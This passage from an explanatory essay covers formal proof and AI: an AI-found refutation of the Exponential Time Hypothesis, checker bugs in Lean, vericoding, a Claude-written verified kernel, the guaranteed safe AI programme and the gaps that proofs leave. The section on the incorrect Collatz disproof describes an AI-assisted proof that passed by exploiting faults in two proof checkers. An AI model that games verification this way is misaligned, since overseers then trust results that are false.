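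People understood the refutation of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* much sooner. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that every three-variable clause in a formula is true. Trying every combination takes 2*ⁿ* attempts. The hypothesis was that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2*ᶜⁿ* for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2*ᶜⁿ* for every such *c*, because its exponent is roughly *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*).

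The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that gave up some of the algorithm's speed for the sake of simplicity. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). They credited ChatGPT with extensive help but said that the main ideas were their own.

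The formal proof left people another job. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, such as finding a large group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Those conclusions have lost that support but may still be true, so someone has to check which ones are supported by another argument. An engineer who replaces a verified part has a similar job, because a proof that the new part meets its own specification doesn't show what else in the design relied on the old one.

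These were also among the most famous problems in mathematics, so experts spent their weekends working on them. A verified controller for a factory pump won't get that much attention, and its users may accept it without ever understanding it.

### When the checker is wrong

Machine-checked proof depends on the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, we always reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof.

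The disproof exploited two unrelated faults. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but the copy in use was a week old and had a bug that let through exactly the kind of expression the disproof put there. De Moura reports that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. Three days after publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

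Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, criticised Lean's design for putting too much into the kernel, and said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, De Moura wrote that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. These are cases of the kind Paulson had not known of, but they don't address his objection to the kernel's size, since a smaller kernel would have fewer places for mistakes.

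A third checker, lean4lean, came with a partial proof that it was correct. It had the same fault as the official kernel, in a part the proof didn't cover yet.

### Programs that come with proofs

In *vericoding*, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a vericoding benchmark in 2025, with 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (which verifies Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Some of the difference probably comes from the tools, because Dafny passes much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model usually has to write more of it. On the related task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

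These scores are old now, and a model has since done something much harder. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new proof checker for Lean. Claude wrote it and proved that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction, provided that a standard form of set theory contains none. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

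Joachim Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, supervised Claude heavily, so con-leche shows what a model can do with an expert's help, not alone. The official kernel, which had just turned out to have faults, checked con-leche's proof. It could in principle have accepted a false proof, but this would matter only if con-leche also had a fault.

The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. So Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to let a false theorem through.

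Proof checkers suit this treatment unusually well because logicians have spent a century working out what a valid proof is, and few other programs have a purpose that is so settled.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024 to extend this kind of assurance from programs to what an AI does in the world. Their scheme, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

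For the infusion pump, the world model might be that a patient's body holds the drug in 40 litres of fluid and clears a tenth of it every hour, and the safety specification might be that the concentration must never exceed 10 mg per litre. At that concentration, the body clears 0.1 × 10 × 40 = 40 mg an hour, so if the concentration starts below the limit, an infusion of up to 40 mg an hour can't push it past. The verifier only has to confirm that the program never sets a higher rate. Up to 40 mg an hour, a neural network could set the rate by methods that nobody understands.

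Doctors would still have to read and check the world model and the specification, even if an AI had helped to write them. They would be reading a description of the patient instead of the program's reasoning, which is better when the description is a line or two of arithmetic. For a system that gives general advice, the world model would have to include how people react to advice, and nobody knows how to write that.

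The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this idea, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme began under the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI". ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", alongside a programme called Scaling Trust. The Safeguarded AI teams include experts in formal verification and category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, as well as people working on how to fit such systems into organisations.

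### What a proof leaves out

The main objection is that a proof covers only the specification and the model of the world. In a patient whose kidneys clear the drug at half the usual speed, an infusion of 40 mg an hour from the pump would bring the drug's concentration to a steady 20 mg per litre, twice the limit, even though the proof contained no error. Similarly, a firm could prove its beam code correct for every span and load, and the beam could still fail under a water tank that nobody had listed.

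When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, researchers published a formal proof that this exchange was secure, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption on nearly every device they tried.

They used an ordinary feature of the exchange, which is that the router resends the third message if it doesn't get a reply. The phone installs the key when it receives this message. When the message arrived again, many phones reinstalled the same key and reset their packet counter. The phone scrambles each packet by combining it with a stream of bits calculated from the key and the counter, so a reset makes it use the same stream twice. An attacker can cancel out the stream by combining two packets scrambled with it, and if she can guess one packet, she can read the other.

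The properties the researchers had proved still held. The key stayed secret, and both devices were who they claimed to be. But the model behind the proof didn't include the moment when a phone installs the key. A computer check of the 2005 proof wouldn't have helped, because the proof contained no mistake.

Supporters of verification can reply that it makes the remaining faults easier to find. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) spent months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Nearly all were where verified code met something unverified, such as the operating system, and a testing tool aimed at those places could detect 13 of the 16. The absence of protocol bugs is strong evidence that the proofs worked, and the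 location of the bugs shows where people with limited time should check.

Designers can also make the world model cautious. If they allow for patients who clear only 4 per cent of the drug an hour, the highest rate they can prove safe drops to 16 mg an hour. The concentration in an ordinary patient would then settle at 4 mg per litre, which may be too low to treat her. Designers can recover some of the lost dose by measuring the concentration as the pump runs and switching to a simple backup when the readings differ from the model's predictions. This works for a drug that builds up over hours, but less well when harm happens all at once.

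The world model can also give probabilities instead of certainties, but then the model's reliability limits how much assurance a proof can provide. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is below one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. The overall chance of harm could still be about 1 per cent. Beyond a certain point, a better proof barely reduces the risk, and effort should go into improving the model instead.

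People can test a specification before they rely on it. *The Twenty Lines* does this by removing one clause at a time and seeing what the remaining clauses allow. Engineers could also ask an AI to search for designs that satisfy the specification but that any sensible person would reject. Each such design points to a missing requirement. As with other testing, a requirement may still be missing even if the search finds nothing.
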